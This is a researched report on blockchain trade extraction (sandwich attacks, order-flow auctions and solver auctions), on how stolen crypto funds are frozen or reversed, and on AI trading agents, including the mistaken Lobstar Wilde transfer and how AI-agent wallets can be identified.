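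The records do not prove that attackers learned of the trades from the auctions. Some trades may have leaked through an unrecorded route, and some "victims" may have been caught between the bot's trades by accident. The percentages are also hard to interpret without each auction's share of all private trades, since an auction that handles most trades will also handle most of the victims' trades. One of the researchers works for Flashbots, which supplied the Blink records and runs a competing auction.

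Many of the victims had little to gain from an auction. For 68% of them, the attacked pool was the only active one for that pair of tokens, so a searcher had nowhere else to trade the pair directly. The researchers simulated back-runs for the 31,259 victims whose attack began in the same block as the victim's trade. They found a direct back-run that would have covered its network fees in only 1.5% of these cases. Longer routes through a third token might have worked in some others. The researchers suggest that auctions hide trades from searchers when the token has no other liquid pool. MEV Blocker's documentation describes a similar rule of withholding trades that are unlikely to attract a back-run.

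None of the auction operators appears to have replied publicly to the study. The protection they promise varies across their own descriptions. MEV Blocker says on its website that searchers "cannot frontrun or sandwich your trades", but admits in its documentation that an open service can't stop searchers from misusing what they see, and claims there only that fake trades hide the real ones in most cases. Flashbots likewise promises in its *MEV Protection Overview* that trades will be hidden from sandwich bots, but warns in its settings guide that each extra builder is one more party to trust.

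### Tron, Base and the blockchains without attacks

Tron orders transactions by arrival, so an attacker's transaction has to reach the block producer before the victim's. The attacks most likely happen because bots with fast connections sometimes get their transactions there first, though the data cannot confirm this.

Justin Sun, Tron's founder, said in 2024 that the rule blocks about 98% of front-running and that the remaining bots mostly fail. *No Place to Hide* disputes this because the 12 bots it found succeeded in 74% to 96% of their attacks. Those rates contradict the claim that the remaining bots mostly fail, but they can't test the 98% figure because they cover only attacks in which the bot had already got ahead of the victim.

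On Base, the attacks came in three short bursts. The first lasted 16 days in August 2023 and coincided with a software fault, since fixed, that exposed pending transactions. Most of the later victims traded in regular patterns that a bot could have predicted without seeing the trades in advance.

The absence of attacks on Arbitrum and Monad does not show that their designs are safer, because Arbitrum's resembles Base's and Monad's resembles Solana's. Monad had been running for only seven months when the data ended, while the first attack found on Solana came more than three years after its launch. Arbitrum also voted in September 2026 to switch to ranking transactions by fee in rounds of 125 milliseconds (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026, *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*).

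### What happened when Solana removed validators?

Solana's designers dropped the public mempool mainly for speed, so calling its trades "protected" overstates the case. Solana also has no public trades to compare them with. Its history still shows how attackers respond when they lose one route of attack.

At first, part of the Solana network had something close to a public mempool. Validators could run software from Jito Labs that held transactions for up to 200 milliseconds, during which searchers could read them. Jito closed this feature in March 2024, citing harm to users, just after attacks had peaked at about 125,000 a day. Organisations that control large amounts of staked SOL, Solana's currency, then acted against validators they suspected of helping attackers. Validators produce blocks in proportion to the SOL that people have assigned to them, so those that lose this support produce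 fewer blocks and earn less.

The table shows what happened after each step. A validator counts as over-represented if its share of attacks was more than 1.5 times its share of blocks.

| Period begins | Event | Attacks per day | Attacks spread over several blocks | Attacks in over-represented validators' blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Jito's mempool is open | 9,000 | 39% | 50% |
| March 2024 | Jito closes it | 28,000 | 13% | 7% |
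| June 2024 | The Solana Foundation withdraws support from some validators | 46,000 | 15% | 16% |
| February 2025 | Marinade, a large staking pool, blocks others | 26,000 | 79% | 9% |
| October 2025 | Jito's staking pool removes more | 20,000 | 96% | 2% |

Attacks became less concentrated among particular validators but did not stop. The daily counts aren't adjusted for trading activity, so they can't show how many attacks each step prevented.

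As the link to validators faded, victims became concentrated among users of certain trading applications. Axiom, a website for trading Solana tokens, accounted for 41% of victims in the second quarter of 2025 and more than 37% in every quarter since. Its share of victims was 14 to 21 times its share of swaps. Some of those victims may have been caught by accident, because more than a third of Solana attacks enclose several trades. Among attacks with a single victim, Axiom's share of victims was typically about 8 times its share of swaps.

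Axiom users have had 21.5 million transactions sandwiched since a protective flag appeared in April 2025, and Axiom had attached the flag to 98.5% of them. The flag is an instruction to Jito's system to reject any bundle (a fixed sequence of transactions) that puts another trade ahead of the user's, but it has no effect on trades that reach a validator by another route. Only 16.5% of the attacks on flagged Axiom trades included the payment that normally goes with a Jito bundle, so most attackers probably avoided Jito's system.

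Axiom seems to set the flag on nearly every trade, so nearly every attacked trade would have it even if the flag blocked many attacks. The 98.5% figure therefore does not show that the flag is useless. A fair test would compare attack rates for similar trades with and without the flag.

The study also could not establish whether the applications leak trades. Their users may simply be easier targets, because they often buy obscure tokens in small pools, where a purchase moves the price more.

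Validators may still be involved in ways that the study's measure would miss. It counts whose blocks the attacks land in, but Helius, which provides access to Solana, points out that a bot that has seen a pending trade can attack it in any validator's block, and that the source of the information is often a validator. *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026) reports an investigation by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs, which alleges that validators sell early access to trades for prices starting at 10 SOL (about $1,000) a month. If this is true, a validator could leak trades without having an unusual number of attacks in its own blocks.

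Jito Labs has defended the industry in general terms. Rettig (2026), in *'Flash Boys' Who Cried Wolf*, likens current alarm about blockchain trading to the alarm about high-frequency stock trading 12 years earlier. The article appeared two months before the study, so it does not address the study's findings.

### Are attacks on layer-2 networks real?

Base and Arbitrum are layer-2 networks, which process transactions themselves and record the results on Ethereum. Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, argue that most apparent sandwiches on such networks are coincidences. They searched five networks from January to September 2025 for cases where one account traded in opposite directions before and after someone else's trade, in the same pool and block. They found about 54,500 cases, including 50,952 on Base, and concluded that roughly 95% did not make economic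 sense as attacks.

One test compares the bot's two trades. A real attacker should sell about as much as it bought, but on Base the two amounts were within 10% of each other in only 14% of cases. Most of the accounts traded very often, and these patterns typically made up less than one in a thousand of their transactions. A bot that trades constantly in both directions will sometimes surround a stranger's trade by chance.

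Their other argument is that an attacker who can't see the queue will rarely get its trades into the right order. They put the chance at 5% to 20%. If $L$ is the pool's depth, $C$ the cost of an attempt and $p$ the chance of success, the smallest trade worth attacking is

$$V_{\min} = 2\sqrt{\frac{L\,C}{p}}.$$

With a depth of $100,000, a cost of 50 cents and a 10% chance, this gives about $1,400, which is more than many people trade on these networks.

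The formula assumes that an attacker does best by buying half as much as the victim, which is wrong for a constant-product pool. In such a pool, apart from fees, the price effects of the attacker's purchase and sale cancel out, so the attacker profits most by buying as much as the victim's slippage tolerance allows. In the earlier example with a 50% tolerance, the searcher's best purchase was more than eight times the victim's. With a 1% tolerance and no pool fee, the smallest trade worth attacking in the $100,000 pool would be about $500. Gogol and colleagues use the same model to estimate that the median pattern lost money, so that estimate is weaker evidence than the comparison of the bot's two trades.

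The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. *No Place to Hide* also rejects accidental patterns, by requiring at least a quarter of a bot's swaps to belong to sandwiches. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would raise its count on Base from 1,889 to 9,144. The only attacks it found there between January and September 2025 were 239 by a single bot, all spanning several blocks. Gogol and colleagues searched only within single blocks, so they could not have found these attacks.

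Both studies describe networks where outsiders mostly could not see pending trades. Order-flow auctions have since started on Base and Arbitrum, and may pass signed trades directly to searchers before the network's operator decides the order of those trades.

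## What is gained by handing a trade to competing solvers?

Traders who hand an order to competing solvers no longer have to choose its route or hide it from attackers, and they sometimes get a better price. Instead of an ordinary transaction, which fixes the route, the trader signs an intent, a message that fixes only the acceptable result, such as "sell 100,000 USDC for at least 47.14 ETH within 30 minutes". Solvers, usually automated, compete to carry it out, and the winner sends its own transaction to the blockchain.

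The 100,000 USDC purchase yields 47.62 ETH from the example pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. If a second, identical pool exists, a solver can spend 50,000 USDC in each and obtain 48.78 ETH. The solver can also sell the trader ETH from its own stock. Canidio and Henneke (2024), in *Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents*, compare an intent to a client's instruction to a stockbroker, who splits it into smaller orders for particular markets. Unlike the stockbroker, solvers usually have to win each job in an auction.

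### CoW Swap's batch auction

CoW Swap is the main website for CoW Protocol, which ran the first auctions of this kind. An order goes through five steps:

1. The trader asks for a quote. The software subtracts fees and the trader's slippage tolerance from it to get the minimum payment.
2. The trader signs the intent, which does not go to the blockchain.
3. CoW collects the waiting orders, and solvers bid on single orders or on groups of them.
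4. CoW rejects any group bid that gives one of its orders less than a bid for that order alone. It then picks the combination of bids that gives traders the most above their minimums.
5. The winning solvers send the trades to the blockchain, where CoW's program blocks any trade that pays less than the signed minimum.

Orders in the same auction that swap the same tokens in the same direction get the same price, according to CoW Protocol's *Fair Combinatorial Batch Auction*. If two traders each spend 100,000 USDC in the example pool, one after the other, the first gets 47.62 ETH and the second gets 43.29. In a batch, each would get 45.45 ETH, so neither would gain by going first. A searcher can still sandwich the solver's transaction, but the solver bears the loss if it obtains less than it bid.

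Until 2025, a single solver won the whole batch. Canidio and Henneke, who both work for CoW Protocol, model the trade-off with two traders and two solvers. In separate auctions, a solver who specialises in one kind of trade can win with a low bid, because its rival is bad at that trade. A single auction for everything forces the solvers to compete harder, but the winner may favour one trader over the other. In the model, the design that replaced the single-winner auction can guarantee each trader more than separate auctions would, but it pays out less in total than the old auction did.

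### Matching opposite orders

CoW stands for "coincidence of wants", meaning that two traders each hold what the other wants. Suppose a second trader wants to sell 50 ETH while the first is buying ETH with 100,000 USDC. If they use the pool separately and arbitrageurs restore its price in between, the buyer gets 47.62 ETH and the seller gets 95,238 USDC. A solver can instead match them at the market price of 2,000 USDC per ETH, so the buyer gets 50 ETH and the seller gets 100,000 USDC. Neither order goes through the pool, so the traders pay no pool fee and leave no price gap for arbitrageurs.

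If the second trader is selling only 20 ETH, the solver can match those 20 ETH with 40,000 of the buyer's USDC and spend the other 60,000 in the pool. The buyer then gets 49.13 ETH in total. CoW Protocol's *Coincidence of Wants* also describes rings, in which three or more traders each supply what the next one wants.

### UniswapX's falling price

UniswapX and 1inch Fusion put each order through a separate Dutch auction, in which the required payment starts high and falls until a solver accepts it. Suppose the required payment for the 100,000 USDC starts at 49 ETH and falls towards the trader's minimum of 47.14 ETH. A solver that can obtain 48.78 ETH from two pools can make a profit, before network fees, as soon as the required payment drops below that amount. Waiting longer would increase its profit, but a rival might take the order first. A solver with no rivals could wait for the minimum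 and keep 1.64 ETH, or about 3,280 USDC.

Before the auction, UniswapX asks professional traders for quotes. The best bidder usually gets the exclusive right to fill the order for about 24 seconds on Ethereum, according to Uniswap's documentation. A rival can sometimes step in by paying whoever placed the order more, for example an extra 0.25%. If the chosen bidder backs out, which Uniswap calls "fading", the order goes to the open auction.

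The trader signs a range of prices, and Uniswap warns that, without safeguards, a dishonest auctioneer could give everyone the worst price in their range. The range is also hard to choose. OpenZeppelin (2023), a security firm, points out that solvers will ignore the order if the trader demands too much, and that the trader will get a poor price if they demand too little.

### Are the prices better?

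Solvers improve prices most on large trades, though the size of the gain depends on which pool the trader would otherwise have used. In *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025) examined trades that solvers completed on Ethereum between August 2023 and February 2024. For each one, they calculated what the trader would have received from Uniswap's largest version 2 or version 3 pool for the same tokens, after network and pool fees. They used the pool's state at the end of the previous block.

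Solvers usually beat the version 2 pool on trades between ETH and USDC, by 1% or more when the trade was above 100 ETH. They typically about matched the version 3 pool or did slightly worse, and only CoW Swap consistently beat it.

| Service | Large trades, compared with version 3 | Small trades |
|---|---|---|
| CoW Swap | More than 0.2% better, sometimes nearly 1.5% | Varied widely |
| 1inch Fusion | 0.05% to 0.1% better | Mostly worse below 1 ETH |
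| UniswapX | Up to 0.1% better | About equal or worse below 5 ETH |

The results for PEPE, a joke token, were nearly the reverse, because most of its liquidity was in version 2. Solvers easily beat the smaller version 3 pool, by more than 5% on CoW Swap trades below 1 ETH, but hardly improved on version 2. Much of the measured gain therefore comes from choosing the pool with more liquidity, which ordinary routing software can also do. The study did not compare solvers with such software.

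Direct matching probably explains little of the gain. Yuminaga and colleagues cite a thesis that found a negligible number of matches on CoW Swap, and in their data more than 85% of CoW Swap trades went through AMMs. On UniswapX, more than 85% of the volume came from professional traders' own holdings.

The comparison overstates the benefit of solvers in some ways, because it leaves out unfilled orders and the time traders spent waiting. CoW and 1inch were also giving solvers 16 million and 10 million of their own tokens a year, which may have paid for some of the better prices. But the simulated pool trades don't include sandwich attacks, so the study understates the benefit for traders who would otherwise have used the public mempool.

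Since December 2025, CoW has charged a fee of about 0.02%, or $20 on a $100,000 trade. Websites that use CoW can add their own fees. CoW Protocol says traders pay nothing for failed orders and receive any improvement on their quote. But *CIP-Draft*, a proposal on CoW's forum that preceded the new fee, said that traders and the protocol were splitting such gains equally.

CoW Swap opened an early version on Solana in November 2026 and waived this fee there for at least a year, according to NewsBTC's *CoW Swap Adds Native Solana Trading With Solver Auctions* (2026).

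### How $50 million became $36,000

On March 12, 2026, a trader used CoW Swap through the website of Aave, a lending service, to exchange $50.4 million in dollar tokens for Aave's own token, AAVE. The trader received about $36,000 worth. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) describes how several failures combined:

- **The quote:** Three solvers responded, and the best offers would have returned $5 million to $6 million, already a loss of about 90%. CoW's checking software rejected these offers because of an outdated limit on computation. The one quote that passed was 150 to 200 times worse, and it became the basis for the trader's minimum.
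- **The auction:** One solver found a better route and won two auctions in a row, but never sent a transaction. It then stopped bidding, which left a much worse bid from another solver.
- **The warning:** Aave's website warned of a 99.9% price impact, and the trader ticked a box to accept it.

The final route went through a pool that held only about $73,000. Half of that was AAVE, so the trader, who bought almost all of the pool's AAVE, could not have received much more than $36,000 worth at any price. According to reports based on blockchain data, the builder Titan took about $34 million from the transaction and a sandwich bot took $9.9 million. CoW found signs that the transaction had leaked from a private channel.

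CoW's program worked as designed, since the trader received at least the signed minimum. The weakness was in how the software chose that minimum. A tight slippage tolerance doesn't protect a trader from a terrible quote. Comparing the quote with prices on other exchanges would have exposed the problem. Aave has since begun blocking swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user changes a setting.

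### How many solvers compete?

A few solvers handle most of the trading on each service. The volumes below come from Canidio and Henneke. The solver shares come from Yuminaga and colleagues and from Zhang's *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges* (2026).

| Service | Volume on Ethereum, September 2025 | Share of the largest solvers |
|---|---|---|
| CoW Swap | $11.2 billion | Largest: 39.5% (December 2025 to March 2026) |
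| 1inch Fusion | $1.8 billion | Top three: 80% (to February 2025) |
| UniswapX | $650 million | Top two: over 90% (to February 2025) |

SCP and Wintermute were the two leading solvers on UniswapX, and they also led arbitrage between exchanges. UniswapX was still concentrated a year later. Zhang reports a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,220 there after late December 2025, which implies that the largest solver averaged at least 52% of the volume.

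CoW Swap became more concentrated after it changed how it pays solvers in December 2025. A winning solver's reward depends on how far its bid beats the next best. CoW used to cap the reward at about 0.012 ETH ($24 at the example price), whatever the size of the order. The cap is now a share of what CoW earns from the trade. The 0.02% fee brings in 20 cents on a $1,000 order and $200 on a $1 million order, so large orders became more attractive to solvers with large stocks of tokens.

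Zhang found that the largest solver's share rose from 29.6% to 39.5% after the change, and the concentration index rose from 1,760 to 2,410. Rizzolver, Kipseli and Tsolver gained the most share, while Barter lost 19 percentage points. The number of active solvers stayed at about 22. Concentration rose for orders above $10,000 and fell for smaller ones.

Most of the overall rise came from Rizzolver, but the pattern by order size remains when it is excluded. With only four size groups, chance would produce the same ordering one time in 24. Zhang found no change in the average price traders received, although the study could have missed a change smaller than about 0.07%.

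Small orders may attract fewer bids. *Exploiting Liquidity Exhaustion Attacks in Intent-Based Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) found that fewer solvers competed for orders below $100 on Mayan Swift, a service for trades between blockchains. Some solvers also handled only certain tokens. The total number of solvers can therefore overstate the competition for a particular trade.

With so few rivals, solvers could collude by agreeing to bid low or by waiting for a falling price to drop further. They could also merge. Barter, then CoW Swap's top solver, bought the code of its rival Copium. DL News' *Ethereum’s solver wars heat up as $19bn Barter acquires competitor Copium* said the deal would reduce competition. None of these studies tests for collusion, and prices alone would make it hard to distinguish from weak competition.

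### What happens to solvers who misbehave?

A solver who wins an order but does not fill it can cost the trader money if the price moves in the meantime. UniswapX temporarily stops sending quote requests to a solver who does this. CoW fines solvers who fail to deliver, but before December 2025 the fine was at most 0.010 ETH per auction, or about $20 at the example price. If that limit still applied in March 2026, the solver who twice failed to deliver on the $50 million order would have paid about $40.

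CoW Protocol's *Solver competition rules* also prohibit subtler misconduct. Solvers may not give a trader a worse price than a listed set of public AMMs would, shift gains from one trader's order to another's, or promise more than they can deliver in order to win. Staff monitor completed trades because CoW's program on the blockchain does not enforce these rules, and solvers must be backed by a bond that can compensate traders.

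If a solver refuses to repay a trader, CoW DAO, the token holders' organisation that governs the protocol, bars the solver from the auctions and publishes the claim. After 72 hours for comments, the DAO can move to seize money from the bond. This resembles a broker's duty to seek the best available price, except that CoW DAO writes the rules, judges the cases and decides the penalties.

Solvers can also cause losses by accident. A faulty program deployed by the solver GlueX let attackers drain fees from CoW's settlement contract. CoW DAO says the contract never stores users' money.

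### What is left for an AI agent to decide?

An AI trading agent that signs intents doesn't need to account for MEV, because the solver chooses the route and deals with searchers. Algithami treats writing intents as a distinct way to connect a language model to a blockchain, and proposes a standard format for them so that other software can check their contents.

The agent still chooses which token to buy, how much to spend, when to trade and the worst price it will accept. Solvers will deliver a worthless token as efficiently as a good one, and they will carry out every trade of an agent that keeps trading back to the token it started with.

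The minimum price matters most, because CoW's program on the blockchain will accept any price that meets it, however bad. Developers don't have to let the model choose this minimum. If ETH costs 2,000 USDC on other exchanges, the surrounding software could refuse to sign any order that sets a minimum below 47 ETH for 100,000 USDC, regardless of the quote.

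## When are blockchain losses reversed?

Five kinds of people or organisations can sometimes undo a loss on a blockchain. They have mostly acted after large thefts, and almost never after a bad trade or a sandwich attack.

| Who has the power | How they use it | Example | Taken | Frozen or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validators and developers | Change the recorded balances | The DAO, 2016 | About $50 million | Nearly all returned |
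| Stablecoin issuers | Freeze tokens they have issued | Binance, October 2026 | $6.43 billion | About $2.8 billion frozen |
| A network's emergency council | Move tokens to a locked address | KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | $71 million frozen |
| The attacker | Return part of the money in a settlement | Mango Markets, 2022 | $110 million | $67 million returned |
| A court | Order people not to move the money | Binance, after the 2026 theft | $6.43 billion | Unknown |

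### Changing the ledger

Developers can reverse a theft by releasing node software with a rule that moves the stolen tokens out of the thief's account at a chosen block, without the thief's signature. The theft itself stays in the ledger's history. This is a type of hard fork, a rule change that splits the chain in two if some nodes refuse to install it, so it works only if most validators, exchanges and users accept it.

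Ethereum reversed a theft in July 2016 by changing its software, a step known as a fork. A month earlier, an attacker had drained about 3.6 million ETH, then worth roughly $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund run by a blockchain program. The fund's code stopped the attacker from withdrawing the ETH for several weeks, which gave developers time to write the fork. The fork moved the ETH to a program from which investors could reclaim their money. Opponents of the fork kept running the old software, and their chain still exists as Ethereum Classic.

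Validators can also refuse to process a thief's transactions. In May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an AMM exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators blocked the accounts that held about $162 million of it, then voted to move that money without the attacker's signature. They couldn't block the rest because the attacker had already moved it to Ethereum.

Smaller networks have forked to recover smaller sums. Gnosis Chain did so to recover $9 million lost in the November 2025 attack on the exchange Balancer, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Ethereum's community has been more reluctant to do this since 2016. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many wallets from the company Parity relied on, locking up about 514,000 ETH, worth some $150 million. Developers proposed a fork to release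 the funds, but Ethereum never adopted it.

### Freezing dollar tokens

Tether, Circle's larger rival, issues a dollar token similar to USDC. The programs that record who owns both tokens reject transfers from any address on a blocklist that only the issuer can edit. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim. Nobody can freeze or reissue ETH or bitcoin this way, so a thief avoids the freeze by swapping stolen dollar tokens for either one before the issuer blocks the address.

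The largest test came after thieves robbed the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that the tracing firm Elliptic estimated that Tether, Circle and an emergency council at Arbitrum froze about 44% of the $6.43 billion stolen. Tether and Circle acted within an hour. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that the thieves moved about 80% of the stolen SOL and converted it to bitcoin to avoid a freeze.

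Basis Desk's *Binance Audits Reserves After $6.3B Hack as Arbitrum Freezes Stolen Funds* (2026) reports that Binance committed $6.34 billion from its own funds and an emergency reserve to cover the loss. Its customers therefore did not have to wait for any of the stolen funds to be recovered.

Issuers have some choice about when to act. Kubinec (2026) reported in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* that critics attacked Circle in April 2026 for failing to freeze money stolen from Drift. Tether offered Drift the funding instead of a reversal.

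### Moving tokens without the owner's key

Arbitrum's token holders elect a Security Council that can change the network's core programs in an emergency. One of these programs, the Inbox, runs on Ethereum and lets people send instructions to Arbitrum. Normally nobody can use it to order a transfer from someone else's account.

The council got around this after the theft of $292 million from KelpDAO, a service that issues tokens backed by staked ETH, in April 2026. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a single operation with three steps:

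1. The council upgraded the Inbox with a function that could send a transaction in the attacker's name without the attacker's signature.
2. It used the function to move 30,766 ETH to an address from which only a further governance action can release it.
3. It restored the original Inbox.

The frozen ETH, about a quarter of the theft, was worth about $71.1 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The tracing firm Global Ledger found another 75,700 ETH, worth about $175 million, on Ethereum itself, which the council does not control. The attacker made the first transfer less than two minutes after the theft and had gathered the money in one wallet within two hours. The council acted two days later, so it succeeded only because the attacker had left some of the ETH on Arbitrum.

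The council used the same method on October 30, after the Binance theft, to freeze 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token. These were worth about $30 million at early November prices, roughly 1% of everything frozen after that theft, and the stablecoin issuers did nearly all of the freezing.

Freezing the tokens was much quicker than returning them. On November 5, Binance asked ARB holders to release them, which it expected to take about 49 days. The process includes a discussion period, two votes and a delay of about 18 days before anyone can move the tokens. 品傳媒 reports that Binance also promised unlimited compensation to the council's members and two Arbitrum organisations if the transfer caused them legal trouble. By early December, holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426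 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

### Bargaining with the attacker

Some attackers return the money themselves. Victims can message an attacker's address and often offer to let the attacker keep a share as a "bounty". The attacker may accept because anyone can trace stolen tokens on the ledger, which makes them hard to spend.

In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from the lending service Euler. Euler offered to let the attacker keep 10%, then announced a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest. The attacker returned nearly all of the money within about three weeks.

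Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from the exchange Mango Markets in October 2022. He called it a legal trading strategy but returned $67 million in a settlement with Mango's token holders (TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*). US prosecutors charged him despite the settlement.

### Is code law?

A court can give orders to people, exchanges and token issuers, though it can't edit a blockchain. Binance says courts in Abu Dhabi granted it a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion (DL News, *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*). Such an order does little against an anonymous thief who holds bitcoin in a private wallet, but it can stop an exchange from cashing the bitcoin out.

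Two US prosecutions have tested the idea that "code is law", meaning that anything a blockchain program allows is permissible. In one, prosecutors said Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of Mango's token, MNGO, and then borrowed against the inflated position with no intention of repaying. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud in 2024.

Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in 2025. He overturned the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, and the wire fraud conviction because he found no material misrepresentation. Pressing a button marked "borrow" was not a false statement, since Mango had no terms of service and no stated duty to repay, and its own software valued the collateral.

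Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argue, DL News reports, that "borrow" plainly implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also point out that people controlled the software and paused it after the attack. The appeal still appears to be pending.

Even the ruling in Eisenberg's favour did not fully accept that code is law. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge assessed the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's software allowed.

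In the case of the Peraire-Bueno brothers, who were acquitted on November 16, 2026, the victims were unusual because they were sandwich bots. The brothers attracted the bots with eight bait transactions. Their validator then signed a block header, which summarizes the block, with two important fields set to zero. The relay revealed the block's contents without checking those fields, so the brothers could replace the transactions with their own. In one example from the trial, a bot swapped $2.3 million of USDC for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens before the brothers interrupted the sequence (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*).

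Judge Clarke ruled that the false fields could not be a material misrepresentation because they had no effect on what the relay did. Toon reports that Clarke also compared the case to Eisenberg's. Prosecutors had argued that the brothers broke a duty to act as "honest" validators. Some crypto lawyers welcomed the ruling because that argument might have let the government write a code of conduct for Ethereum.

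Eisenberg's case may not be over, because an appeals court could restore the jury's verdict against him without another trial. The brothers' criminal case is over. Their jury never reached a verdict, so undoing their acquittal would require a new trial, which the US ban on double jeopardy rules out. The owners of the bots could still sue the brothers, but the criminal court can't order repayment without a conviction.

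### How much comes back?

The security firm Blockaid surveyed 60 attacks in which thieves took $1.18 billion. Victims recovered only 0.8%, about $9 million, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies*. Another $287 million was traceable, but nobody could freeze it. The thieves moved the money in a median of 17 minutes, which leaves little time for an issuer to act and almost none for a vote.

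That percentage depends heavily on which thefts are in the sample. Adding one case like Mango Markets, where $67 million of $110 million was returned, would raise it to about 6%. Some frozen money may also reach its owners later. The survey is therefore good evidence that recovery is unusual, but only a rough estimate of the average rate.

### Why thefts and not sandwiches?

Sandwich victims go without refunds because each attack takes too little to justify the effort of recovering it. Sandwich attackers on Solana made about $345 million in three years, more than the thief took from KelpDAO, but they made it over 28 million attacks, at an average of about $12 each. Nobody would spend seven weeks and offer legal guarantees to recover $12, as Binance could to recover $30 million.

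Consent also seems to matter. A thief takes tokens without the owner's consent, while a sandwiched trader signed the trade and received at least the minimum amount specified in it. If validators reversed such a trade, they would have to decide which signed trades were unfair, and other traders could no longer rely on a completed swap being final.

The $50.4 million trade on CoW Swap in March 2026 helps to show whether reversal depends on the size of a loss or on the victim's consent. The trader lost about as many dollars as The DAO's investors, on the same blockchain, but had ticked a box accepting the price impact, and Ethereum did not fork to reverse the loss. However, the ETH stolen from The DAO was more than 4% of all ETH in existence, while $50 million was a tiny fraction of the total in 2026, so Ethereum might not have forked for a theft of that size either.

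CoW DAO's solver bonds are a narrow exception, since they cover misconduct by a solver but not a trader's own mistakes.

### Lobstar Wilde's $40,000 mistake

An AI trading agent can also lose money by signing a mistaken transfer. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an agent called Lobstar Wilde on February 20, 2026, with $50,000 in SOL and the goal of turning it into $1 million. Strangers then created a joke token called LOBSTAR, directed its fees to the agent's wallet, and gave the agent about 5% of the supply, according to the crypto news site ForkLog.

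Two days after the launch, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent all of its LOBSTAR instead, about 52.4 million tokens. Pash blamed a session reset that wiped the agent's memory (DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*). Other observers suspected a misplaced decimal point or an interface fault (Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR*, 2026), and both explanations could be true.

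Reported values for the tokens differ. The figure of $250,000 matches the agent's own post about the mistake, while Whale Alert gives $441,788. Both figures are for the same number of tokens, so they must be based on different prices, about 0.48 and 0.84 cents per token, probably taken at different times. LOBSTAR's price rose about 32% after the transfer, but that would raise $250,000 only to $330,000, which explains less than half of the gap.

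Neither figure is a good estimate of what the agent could have sold the tokens for, because selling 5% of a token's supply would push its price down sharply. The recipient made about $40,000 by selling at least some of them. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* mentions speculation that the transfer was a publicity stunt. The agent's wallet received fees from LOBSTAR, so the attention may have offset some of the loss.

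There is no sign that the recipient returned anything. Solana's validators had no theft to respond to, and the token, a joke made by strangers, probably had no issuer who would freeze it. Many legal systems let people recover mistaken payments, so Pash might have been able to sue, but would first have had to identify the recipient.

A regulated firm may offer an agent's owner little more protection. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) found that the terms for AI trading agents at Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer.

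## How can AI-agent wallets be identified, and what do their accounts show?

A blockchain records which wallet made a trade, but not whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose it. Researchers therefore identify AI agents from other evidence, most of which comes from the people who run or promote them. In one study of 11 AI-agent projects, the treasuries had gained money while token holders had lost it, but neither result measures how well AI models trade.

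### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves only that whoever approved the trade had access to the private key. Suppose a wallet buys 1 ETH at noon. The transaction looks the same whether the owner pressed a button, a bot buys 1 ETH every day at noon, a language model read the news and decided to buy, or the model suggested the trade and a person approved it.

When Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens, the ledger recorded only the transfer. People could debate what had gone wrong largely because the agent and its maker posted about it.

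Even when an agent's software is public, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the agent made a trade by itself or a person signed it. This is true of agents built with ElizaOS, a popular open-source framework in which trading is an optional add-on. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) point out in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* that outsiders can read the framework's code but not a particular agent's settings.

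### Five kinds of evidence

Each way of finding AI agents counts some wallets that it shouldn't and misses others.

| Evidence | Wallets wrongly counted | AI agents missed |
|---|---|---|
| The project publishes its treasury's address | Wallets that a person operates by hand | Agents that trade from their users' own wallets |
| The agent appears in a public registry | Unused placeholders and ordinary programs | Agents that nobody registered |
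| An agent platform created the wallet | Idle agents and simple scripts | Agents built elsewhere |
| The wallet behaves like software | Conventional bots | Agents that trade rarely or irregularly |
| Secure hardware vouches for the code | Programs that follow fixed rules or a person's orders | Agents that run on ordinary computers |

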